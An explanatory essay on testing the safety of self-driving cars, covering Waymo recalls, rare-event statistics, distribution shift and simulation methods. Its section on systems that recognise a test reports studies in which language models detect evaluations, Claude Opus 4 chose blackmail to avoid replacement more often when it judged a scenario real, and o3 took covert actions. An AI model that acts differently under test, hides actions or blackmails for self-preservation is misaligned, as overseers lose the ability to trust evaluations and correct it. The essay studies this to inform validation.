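ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when part of a car malfunctions, while its companion standard, ISO 21448, covers those that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate. Engineers call the subject of ISO 21448 the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. For example, low sun might dazzle a working camera so that the car fails to detect a pedestrian. The low sun is a triggering condition, a feature of the situation that sets off the dangerous behaviour.

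Engineers using the standard divide situations into four groups, according to whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They try to shrink both hazardous groups. For known hazards, they can improve the design or restrict where the car drives, and then test the result. They have to search for unknown hazards through long road tests, varied simulations and analysis of the car's weaknesses. When a search finds a new triggering condition, the hazard becomes known. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes a repeated process that should leave fewer hazards of both kinds after each round.

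Some searches for unknown hazards look for statistical signs of them. When a system makes more perception errors than known conditions explain, *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) proposes attributing the excess to a new triggering condition. Other searches use statistics to choose which tests to run. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) found up to twice as many failures this way as with random sampling.

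No search can show that every hazard has been found. Developers therefore have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, which brings back the problem of how much testing is enough. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that safety standards for computer-based systems concentrate on identified hazards and assume that a human is supervising. A human driver can deal with many dangers that no engineer listed, but a system without a driver has to deal with them itself.

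### Waymo's flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's filing with the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), says the car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down, but kept driving. The flood washed it into a creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt. By then, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver.

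Waymo owned all 3,791 vehicles it recalled and didn't need to bring them in for repair. On the day of the incident, it had already restricted when and where its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and changes to their maps. When it filed the report in May, it was still developing a final remedy.

Flooding in San Antonio was foreseeable. Although Waymo had carried passengers there only since February, engineers could have estimated from weather records how often the city's roads flood. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) instead estimates how often a type of situation arises by counting its occurrences in driving data, which can miss rare conditions. Data from a few dry months, for example, might include no floods.

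The car's response also shows that its developers had considered water on the road. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) reports that earlier versions sometimes stopped in traffic for small puddles, and suggests that the newer behaviour was an overcorrection. In operation, slowing down was not enough on a faster road with deep water. Waymo's filing doesn't state a cause, so outsiders can't tell whether its engineers overlooked this combination or tested it and misjudged the danger.

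There had also been warnings. SFist mentions videos of Waymo cars stalling on flooded streets in Austin, and Engadget's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis* describes the San Antonio incident as the second there within a month to involve flooding. The recall therefore does little to show that the failure was unpredictable, but it is good evidence that a fleet can drive a very long way before a foreseeable hazard exposes a serious weakness.

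The interim restrictions did not keep the cars out of floods. On 20 May, a storm dropped more than 2 inches of rain on Atlanta during rush hour, and an empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road. A journalist riding in another got stuck three times, according to her newspaper, AJC (2026). Her car first tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. It later drove onto a flooded road at normal speed. Waymo halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and service in San Antonio had already stopped, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

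Waymo's filing shows that the interim remedy restricted where and when the cars drove, although The Next Web described it as a software patch. The remedy therefore depended on knowing where floods were likely, and Waymo blamed its failure on the storm's "unpredicted and rapid nature". When AJC asked how a car would respond to a flood from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would predict, Waymo did not answer.

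The burst main shows why hazards should be grouped by the repair that covers them. A car that can recognise deep water and stop is protected from both storm floods and burst mains, but if the company relies on weather forecasts to keep its cars away, burst mains remain a separate hazard. Even stopping safely can cause trouble. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company paused service in November after several cars that couldn't navigate flooded streets caused traffic jams. In July, Waymo had reported another weakness in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which says that its cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed.

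### Whether the total crash rate already covers unlisted hazards

A defender of the track record can reply that passengers don't need a list of hazards. A crash counts towards the total whether or not anyone predicted its cause. The two fleets in the earlier example fail equally often, and 1,000 failures are enough to measure either rate to within about 6%. As long as conditions and software stay the same, passengers have no reason to prefer the fleet with fewer kinds of failure.

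For common harms of limited size, total failure rates can measure safety without a list of hazards. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes includes injuries from hazards that nobody listed. The rule of three doesn't need a list either, because a bound on the total failure rate covers every kind of failure, including those that haven't happened yet. But a total rate doesn't show whether a company can become much safer by fixing the failures it sees, because that depends on how many kinds of failure remain.

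The reply also fails when a rare event could do far more harm than an ordinary crash. Koopman compares this to studying a million Powerball lottery tickets. The sample would include small prizes and perhaps one of $50,000, but almost certainly not the grand prize, which has odds of about 1 in 292 million.

Suppose a self-driving fleet's ordinary crashes kill 0.5 people per 100 million miles, about half the human rate. The fleet also causes a disaster that kills 200 people once every 10 billion miles, on average. The disasters add 2 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes the fleet more than twice as deadly as human drivers overall. Yet it has about a 90% chance of driving its first billion miles without a disaster. It would then have caused about five deaths and would appear twice as safe as human drivers.

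The rule of three gives little protection here. After n miles without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the deaths that disasters might cause per mile is

3h/n

where h is the number of people each disaster would kill. After a billion miles, this comes to 60 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that disasters add no more than 1 would take 60 billion miles, or about 300 years at Waymo's current pace of 50 million miles a quarter. If the worst possible event killed four people, 1.2 billion miles would be enough. If there is no limit to h, no amount of driving is enough, and Li and colleagues note that this is true of any method based on sampling.

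Economists and statisticians often see this problem in records of losses. RFF's *Fat-Tailed Distributions* lists flood damage, crop losses and natural disasters among the harms whose largest cases can be far larger than the rest. A single car crash rarely kills more than a few people, so the total crash rate reasonably indicates most of the danger from one taxi. A fleet could cause a larger disaster if many cars failed together at a bad moment.

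*Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, by Yoshida, reports that hundreds of Waymo cars stalled when the power failed across parts of San Francisco in December 2025. By Waymo's account, its remote staff couldn't keep up with the cars' requests for help at traffic lights that had gone dark. The stalled cars caused gridlock, but the same failure could be much worse if they blocked the only road out of a town during a wildfire. Koopman urges companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before they have been through one, and to have enough remote staff for a sudden surge in requests. A company could also limit how many of its cars may use an evacuation route at once. These measures reduce h, the harm that a single event can do, and engineers can assess them without waiting for a disaster.

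## When the system or its surroundings change

Streets, weather and software change, so a fleet's record may come from roads it no longer drives on or software it no longer runs. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the evidence about a system and the conditions in which it operates. It occurs, for example, when a robotaxi company expands to a snowy city or starts taking passengers to the airport by freeway.

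In the simplest case, the new driving is a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar conditions. If s is the share of miles in unfamiliar conditions, then

new failure rate = (1 − s) × familiar rate + s × unfamiliar rate

Suppose a fleet has one fatal failure per 100 million miles (10⁻⁸ per mile) on its usual roads. It moves to a city where 5% of its miles are on snow, and on snow it has one fatal failure per million miles (10⁻⁶ per mile). Its new rate is 0.95 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.05 × 10⁻⁶, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. This is about six times its old rate, and 84% of the fatal failures happen on snow.

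No amount of driving on dry roads can put an upper limit on the car's failure rate in snow. After a billion dry miles, an assessor would know the dry-road rate well, but the record would be the same whether the car handled snow perfectly or crashed in every snowy mile.

To learn the second rate, the company has to drive on snow. By the rule of three, it needs 3 million snowy miles without a fatal failure to show that this rate is no higher than 10⁻⁶, which takes 60 million miles of ordinary service, where 5% of miles are snowy. To show that snow adds no more than 10⁻⁸ to the overall rate, it needs 15 million snowy miles, or 300 million miles in all. A company with no record would need the same 300 million miles to show an overall rate no higher than 10⁻⁸, so the dry record doesn't shorten the test for snow.

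A shift is easier to handle if it changes only how often familiar conditions occur. If a fleet that has already driven widely on snow moves to a snowier city, its assessor can put the new share of snow driving into the formula. Waymo, however, acknowledges that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash data nor its human benchmark covers snow.

Unfamiliar roads usually resemble familiar ones, which is some reason to expect similar results. Waymo's five areas differ in layout and traffic, yet its rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Engineers could reasonably expect a rate near that range in another warm American city. But this prediction depends on their judgement of which differences between cities matter, and they can be wrong.

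### Ariane 5's new flight path

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure*, the report of an inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the loss to alignment software reused from Ariane 4.

This software prepared the navigation unit for launch, but an Ariane 4 requirement kept it running for about 40 seconds of flight. During that time, it converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. Ariane 4's flight path kept the number well below this limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number exceeded the limit, the conversion failed and the navigation unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data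 and steered the rocket so sharply that it broke apart.

Ariane 4's engineers had found seven numbers that might overflow. They protected four of them and left the other three because they expected physical limits or a wide margin to keep them in range. That expectation was correct for Ariane 4. Nobody tested the unit on Ariane 5's flight path before the launch, and the board later concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

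In terms of the formula, the early part of the flight was entirely unfamiliar, and the failure rate there was 100%. No number of further successful Ariane 4 launches would have revealed this.

### Waymo's cars on freeways

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo robotaxis begin using freeways in San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles*. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". Waymo also expected collisions there to be more severe, and said that construction and police activity, both of which later caused trouble, can differ from what its cars meet on ordinary streets.

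On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. According to Waymo's recall filing with NHTSA, the company then restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or may have failed to recognise the construction zone. The company restricted freeway driving the next day and decided on a recall in June.

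The repair included new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and enabled remote staff to help more. It began updating cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June.

The incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer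 swerved in front of it to slow it down.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that they had continued after Waymo's corrections following the May incidents. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its new corrections work. Waymo has also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, but still tests there with specialists behind the wheel.

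Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The first, numbered 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final repair at the end of November and was keeping its driverless cars off freeways in the meantime. The second concerns people directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car was obeying an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating its cars for this problem on 6 November.

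Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and, according to Potter, called them "largely isolated". Eleven incidents in 40 days are hard to describe that way. The June repair didn't stop the incursions, and outsiders can't tell whether it made them rarer, because they can't calculate a rate unless Waymo publishes its freeway mileage separately. Waymo's low crash rate doesn't show whether the repair helped either, since the company's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets.

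### School buses and a software update

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software update released on 20 August 2025, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars had already driven more than 100 million miles by that July. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, so that children can cross.

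According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on. Neither part had caused this behaviour before the update, so the miles driven before then provided no evidence of how often the combination would fail.

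Waymo noticed an event of this kind on 22 September and identified the cause in October, after the rate of such events had risen. It repaired all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The filing attributes 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault. By then, the Austin school district had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. In one, a student was still in the road, according to KIOS's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

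When Waymo announced the recall in December, it said its recent updates were sufficient and declined to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But on 12 January 2026, another of its cars passed a school bus in Austin as children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, says the car stopped correctly and sent a remote agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

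The repair may have worked as Waymo intended in this case, since the software did stop for the bus. The car still failed because its safety also depended on the agent, and the update could not correct the agent's answer.

NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the repair was adequate. The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026" (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). The inquiry has not yet reached a finding, and the total number of incidents is confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

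The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, but almost a year passed between the repair and the inquiry. If there were 10 incidents in the first two months and 12 in the next twelve, most would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate had fallen by 80%. The repair did not remove every cause, since incidents continued after it.

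### How much driving shows that a repair works

Waymo's reply about citations can be checked roughly with the rule of three. The 12 citations came in the about nine weeks between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair, or about 1.3 a week. If nothing had changed, three more would be expected in a little over two weeks. The table shows how long Waymo would have to go without a citation to support stronger claims, assuming the same number of encounters with school buses each week.

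| Claim about the citation rate, with 95% confidence | School weeks needed without a citation |
|---|---|
| It has fallen | 2.3 |
| It has fallen by at least 90% | 23 |
| It has fallen by at least 99% | 225 |

There were about 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, excluding the summer holiday. At the old rate, Waymo would have expected about 27 citations in that time. If it received none, its citation rate has probably fallen by at least 89%. This is good evidence of an improvement, and a larger fleet would make it stronger.

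Citations are weaker evidence about how the cars behave, because someone has to record a violation and act on it. Outsiders also don't know how often the cars met a stopped school bus, so they can't estimate the chance of a failure at each encounter. Showing that a car wrongly passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses would take 3,000 encounters without a failure, and someone would have to check every one.

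The freeway repair shows how easily an assessor could stop testing too soon. Over 38 days in April and May, 13 cars entered construction zones. If each car counts as an independent failure, about 88 days without another incursion would show that the rate had fallen by at least 90%. But the 13 incursions happened on only three dates, probably because cars with the same software made the same mistake at the same closures. If each date counts as one failure, showing the same reduction would take about 380 days without an incursion.

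Waymo's cars returned to freeways on 25 June, and the next 88 days ended on 21 September. If there had been no incursions by then, an assessor who counted cars would have declared the repair a success ten days before the start of the period in which Waymo counted eight more incursions. These figures are rough because Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and roadworks vary with the season. A better test would count how many closures the cars encountered and how many they handled correctly.

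### Carrying a record over to a new version

Waymo's published crash rates combine every version of its software. The company defends this by noting that dividing the miles into smaller groups makes each comparison less certain, and that its fleet has grown so fast that recent miles already make up a large share of the total. It adds that researchers commonly group versions of older safety technology together. Studies of automatic emergency braking, for example, often combine systems from several manufacturers.

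Pooling is reasonable for estimating the effect of Waymo's service so far, but it is much less useful for detecting whether the latest version is worse. Suppose the fleet had its current average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its first 220 million miles, and a bad update then doubled the rate for the latest 51 million. The pooled reduction compared with human drivers would fall only from 82% to 79%.

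The latest quarter alone would make the problem obvious, with about 69 injury crashes instead of 34. Waymo's argument about small groups is therefore weak for injury crashes across the whole fleet. It is stronger for serious crashes, which the fleet has had about once every 90 million miles. Doubling that rate would probably add no more than one serious crash in a quarter, an increase that nobody could distinguish from chance.

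Waymo approves new software without relying on the pooled crash record. It says it tests each new version against its own criteria before release and later uses the crash record to check this process. This is sensible, but it means that trust in today's software depends mainly on the tests before release and on how well earlier versions that passed them have performed.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced…*, found that using the old version's record to assess the new one can lead to too much confidence, even when the new version is at least as good. If an assessor uses a belief about the old software's failure rate as the prior for the new software, the result may be too optimistic after a successful test, although the prior may seem cautious because the new software is no worse.

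For example, suppose the old version fails either once per million miles or once per 100 million, and the assessor gives each possibility a 50% chance. The assessor uses the same prior for the new version, which then drives 3 million miles without a failure. A car that failed once per million miles would have a 5% chance of doing so, so the assessor's confidence in the better rate rises to 95%.

But suppose the update has improved the bad case, so that a bad car now fails once per 5 million miles instead of once per million. Although the new version is no worse than the old one, bad software is now harder to detect. A bad car has a 55% chance of passing the test, so the assessor should be only 64% confident in the better rate.

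The argument also has to hold for every update. If each update has a 99% chance of doing no harm, independently of the others, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the next 20 will make the car worse. Frequent updates therefore weaken the evidence from an old record, even when most of them are improvements.

### One fault in every car

A software defect can affect every vehicle in a fleet, while a human driver's mistake near a school bus affects only one car. In its recall filing about school buses, Waymo estimated that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect, because they all ran the same software.

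Shared faults can change the harm that failures cause without changing the average failure rate. Suppose that each of 4,000 taxis stalls on an average of one day in 1,000. If they stall independently, about four stall on a typical day, and more than ten stall only about once a year. If one shared fault causes all the stalls, no taxis stall on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 4,000 stall on the other. Each taxi has the same average failure rate in both cases, but the fleet with the shared fault has a 69% chance of going a year without a stall, so it might look more reliable.

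The San Francisco power cut caused a failure of this kind because Waymo's cars had the same difficulty with unlit signals and relied on the same limited supply of remote agents. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises*, an aggregated news report, says that people had to retrieve at least 63 of the stalled cars and that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes.

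Shared software makes repairs faster too. After Waymo found the school-bus fault, it updated its whole fleet in twelve days, faster than anyone could retrain every human driver. Companies can also limit the damage from a bad update by installing each update in a few cars first.

A small first stage catches only common faults. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. If the company had given the faulty software to 1% of the fleet for two weeks, those cars would have driven 40,000 miles. The fault led to roughly one citation per 1.5 million miles, so the trial would have had less than a 3% chance of producing a citation. Even if there were ten incidents for every citation, the chance of seeing an incident would have been about 23%. The company could have improved these odds by sending the trial cars past schools, but only if it already suspected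 a problem with school buses.

### Systems that recognise a test

Testing can itself cause a distribution shift if a system behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and other signals to detect an official emissions test. The software turned the emission controls fully on during tests and reduced them in normal driving. In 2015, American regulators said that the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level on the road. Repeating the same laboratory test would not have revealed these emissions, because the software would have turned the controls fully on each time.

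Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, can learn to distinguish tests from real use without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. When they compared a randomly chosen test with a randomly chosen real case, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had rated the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Human volunteers did so 92% of the time. Both the models and the volunteers were better at recognising tests when the transcripts showed a model acting as an agent, using tools to complete a task, than when they showed ordinary conversations.

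Recognising a test matters for validation only if it changes behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed models in a fictional company where they could blackmail an executive to prevent their own replacement. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. The scenario was artificial, and a model's written reasoning may not show what determined its choice. The comparison also doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the difference.

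In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) examined whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. The rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the model's reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests, although the study does not show that this explains most of it.

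By 2026, the problem had begun to limit what testers could conclude. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model that February, describes preliminary tests by the outside evaluator Apollo Research. Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model frequently said it was being tested. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments.

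The mixture formula shows why more testing of the same kind doesn't help. Suppose a model behaves badly in 6.5% of the cases it classifies as tests and 55.1% of those it classifies as real, and it correctly classifies 90% of tests. Testers would see bad behaviour in about 11% of runs. If the model classifies everything in service as real, the rate there will be about 55%. Ten thousand test runs would estimate the 11% very precisely, but the estimate would be no closer to 55%.

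Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, or replay tasks that real users have given the model. They can also measure how the model's behaviour changes when they add or remove clues that it is being tested. Records of real use avoid artificial scenarios, but a system might still behave differently in the parts of its work that people are likely to check.

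## Simulation, accelerated testing and near misses

A company that updates its software every few weeks can't drive hundreds of millions of miles with each version, but it can test every version in simulated traffic before release. Rare failures are also rare in a realistic simulation, so engineers have developed ways to make them happen more often in the simulator and then work out how often they would happen on the road.

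### The cost of random simulation

In the simplest method, engineers draw situations at random, as often as each occurs on the road, and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, then n runs produce about np failures. As with deaths in road tests, the relative error is about one over the square root of the count. Getting it down to 10% takes about 100 failures, so

n ≈ 100/p

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, give the example of a failure probability of one in 100,000, which takes about 10 million runs.

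Whether 10 million runs is too many depends on the simulator. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) took about 26 hours to simulate 2,000 random drives in which another vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving truck. At that speed, 10 million runs would take one machine 15 years and cost about $157,000 at the study's cloud computing price of $1.20 an hour. A company could afford that, and could finish within a week on 1,000 machines. But for a failure probability of one in 100 million, the runs would cost about $157 million for just one type of situation and one version of the software.

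### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for this. Each run gets a weight:

w = true probability of the situation ÷ probability with which testers sampled it

The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose another car cuts in very close on one drive in 10,000, and the taxi crashes in 10% of these cases and never otherwise. The true crash probability is one in 100,000 drives. Testers put a close cut-in into half of their runs, so each of those runs has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002. In 2,000 runs they see about 1,000 close cut-ins and 100 crashes. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 2,000, which is one in 100,000. Its precision is about 10%, which would take about 10 million runs if close cut-ins occurred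 at their natural rate.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard proof that such estimates are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over many repetitions. But a company normally runs the test only once, and a single estimate can be badly wrong if the testers have misjudged where the failures are. Suppose that on one drive in 1,000 a pedestrian also steps out from behind a parked van, and the taxi hits the pedestrian in 1% of these cases. This doubles the true crash probability to two in 100,000. If the testers include the van in only one run in 100,000, their 2,000 runs have a 2% chance of containing it even once, so almost every such test would give half the true figure. About one test in 5,000 would include a crash with the pedestrian. That crash would have a weight of 100 and push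 the estimate up to 5%. These rare overestimates bring the average over all the tests up to the true figure.

Dietrich and colleagues prevent such extreme weights by drawing a fixed share of the runs from ordinary conditions. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2. They also derive an upper confidence bound that holds even if the testers concentrated on the wrong situations. With 2,000 runs, half of them ordinary, the 95% bound can't fall below about 0.9%, which is 860 times the estimate in the cut-in example. Lowering it to about one in 100,000 would take at least 1.7 million runs. Most of the reduction in runs therefore comes from knowing where failures are likely, and a guarantee that doesn't rely on this knowledge still requires a very large number of runs.

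### Subset simulation

Subset simulation splits a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. Engineers need a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between the taxi and another vehicle. They then proceed as follows:

1. Simulate 20,000 random drives and find the gap that only the closest tenth of them fall below.
2. Make small changes to those drives, keeping only the changed versions that still fall below that gap, until there are 20,000 again.
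3. Find the smaller gap that only a tenth of the new drives fall below, and repeat until the gap reaches zero, which is a collision.

The probability of a collision is the product of the steps:

p = P(first gap) × P(second gap, given the first) × … × P(collision, given the last gap)

Five steps of one in ten give one in 100,000. By Wang and colleagues' reckoning, this takes about 100,000 runs rather than 10 million.

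The method's weakness is its measure of closeness to failure, because Wang and colleagues say that choosing one takes detailed knowledge of how the system fails. If the taxi occasionally fails to recognise a lorry lying across the road, the gap to other vehicles may give no early sign of it. The closest tenth of the first drives might all be in slow, dense traffic. The later steps would then simulate minor scrapes and might never include the lorry.

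### Searching for failures in a commercial truck

Engineers who want to repair a system can search for failures without estimating how often they occur. Adaptive stress testing does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most points. The program disturbs the simulation, for example by adding errors to what the vehicle's sensors report. It loses points if a run ends without a collision, and it loses more the further the vehicle stayed from danger. It also loses points for improbable disturbances, so it looks for the most likely way to cause a crash.

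Warner and colleagues tried this on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck, with funding from the truck's developer, Torc Robotics. Earlier demonstrations had mostly used simple academic driving models. In their main scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a motorway, and the program shifts where the truck perceives that vehicle to be. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs with random errors. The search program caused collisions in 87.7% of its 1,000 training runs and 94.6% of 300 later evaluation runs.

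The researchers also tested diffusion-based failure sampling, which uses the most dangerous errors found so far to train a generative model of the kind that produces images. It caused collisions in only 3.1% of 300 evaluation runs, but these collisions were more varied and needed much more plausible errors than those from adaptive stress testing, which had largely learned one pattern and kept repeating it.

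These percentages measure how well the search programs had learned to cause crashes, so they do not mean that the truck would crash in 94.6% of cut-ins, or in 3.1%. Only the random runs in the study give evidence of how often it would crash. There were no collisions in 2,000 of these runs, so by the rule of three the truck crashes in at most 0.15% of such cut-ins, or 15 in 10,000, if the simulator and the assumed sensor errors are realistic.

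The collisions are more useful for diagnosis. Warner and colleagues sorted 300 of them into three typical patterns of sensor error. When they replayed these patterns, the truck collided again in every scenario they tried. Errors in measuring how far ahead the other vehicle was mattered more than errors in measuring its sideways position, so engineers know to improve the distance measurement first.

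### Accelerated traffic tests at Michigan

The best-known claim of a large speed-up comes from a 2023 paper in *Nature* by Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) reports that their method reduces the miles needed for testing by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, although its headline gives a factor of 1,000 for time and cost. The researchers drove real cars on test tracks among virtual vehicles trained only on the dangerous moments in traffic data, leaving out the long stretches of normal driving.

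In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe how they now apply importance sampling to whole streets of traffic. At each moment, the simulator identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent, while the others drive normally. If the simulator raises a driver's chance of running a red light at that moment from its natural one in 100,000 to one in 100, a run in which the driver does so has its weight divided by 1,000. The final weight is the product of these corrections over the run.

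*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the method to test Autoware, an open-source driving system. In about 3,500 simulated laps of a small town, the paper estimated 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers.

This result doesn't yet show that the method works for very safe cars. At 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, random simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so the acceleration was hardly necessary. A car as safe as a human driver would need about 33 million simulated miles to produce as many, and the weights have to be accurate for cars that safe.

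The laps did reveal faults that nobody had been looking for. In one roundabout, Autoware sometimes froze after another vehicle edged into its path, but only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions. Liu and colleagues reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

### Scenario-based testing

In scenario-based testing, engineers choose types of situation, such as a cut-in or a pedestrian crossing, and test several versions of each. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware 14 such tests, and it passed six. It hit nobody at a marked crossing, but it had a collision in 79% of the cases in which a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. They also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software on a track, using a dummy car and a dummy child, and it passed all ten cases.

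Failing such a test can show that a car lacks a basic skill, but a pass is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues attach a confidence level to a pass by assuming that if a car handles one case, it will very probably handle others with slightly different speeds or distances. Autoware's roundabout fault is a counterexample, because a small change in the vehicles' positions determined whether the car drove on or froze.

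Zhao and colleagues argued in 2025 that scenario-based testing lacks a statistical foundation. Engineers have no principled rule for when to stop, and they can't say how much risk remains after a car has passed. To calculate the overall failure probability, they need the same kind of weighted average as for dry and snowy roads:

p = f₁θ₁ + f₂θ₂ + … + fₖθₖ

where each f is how often a type of situation occurs and each θ is the chance that the car fails in it. A test programme that covers every type may still provide none of the f values. A car that passes 99% of its scenarios could be excellent if the other 1% almost never occur, or dangerous if it meets them every day.

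Choosing scenarios is not always the best way to find faults either. Suppose engineers have 1,000 tests to divide equally among 100 types of situation, so that each type gets ten. The car has one fault, which affects only one type:

| How often the affected type occurs | Chance of failure when it does | Chance of finding the fault with 10 tests of each type | Chance with 1,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
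| One drive in 1,000 | 10% | 65% | 10% |
| One drive in 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 63% |

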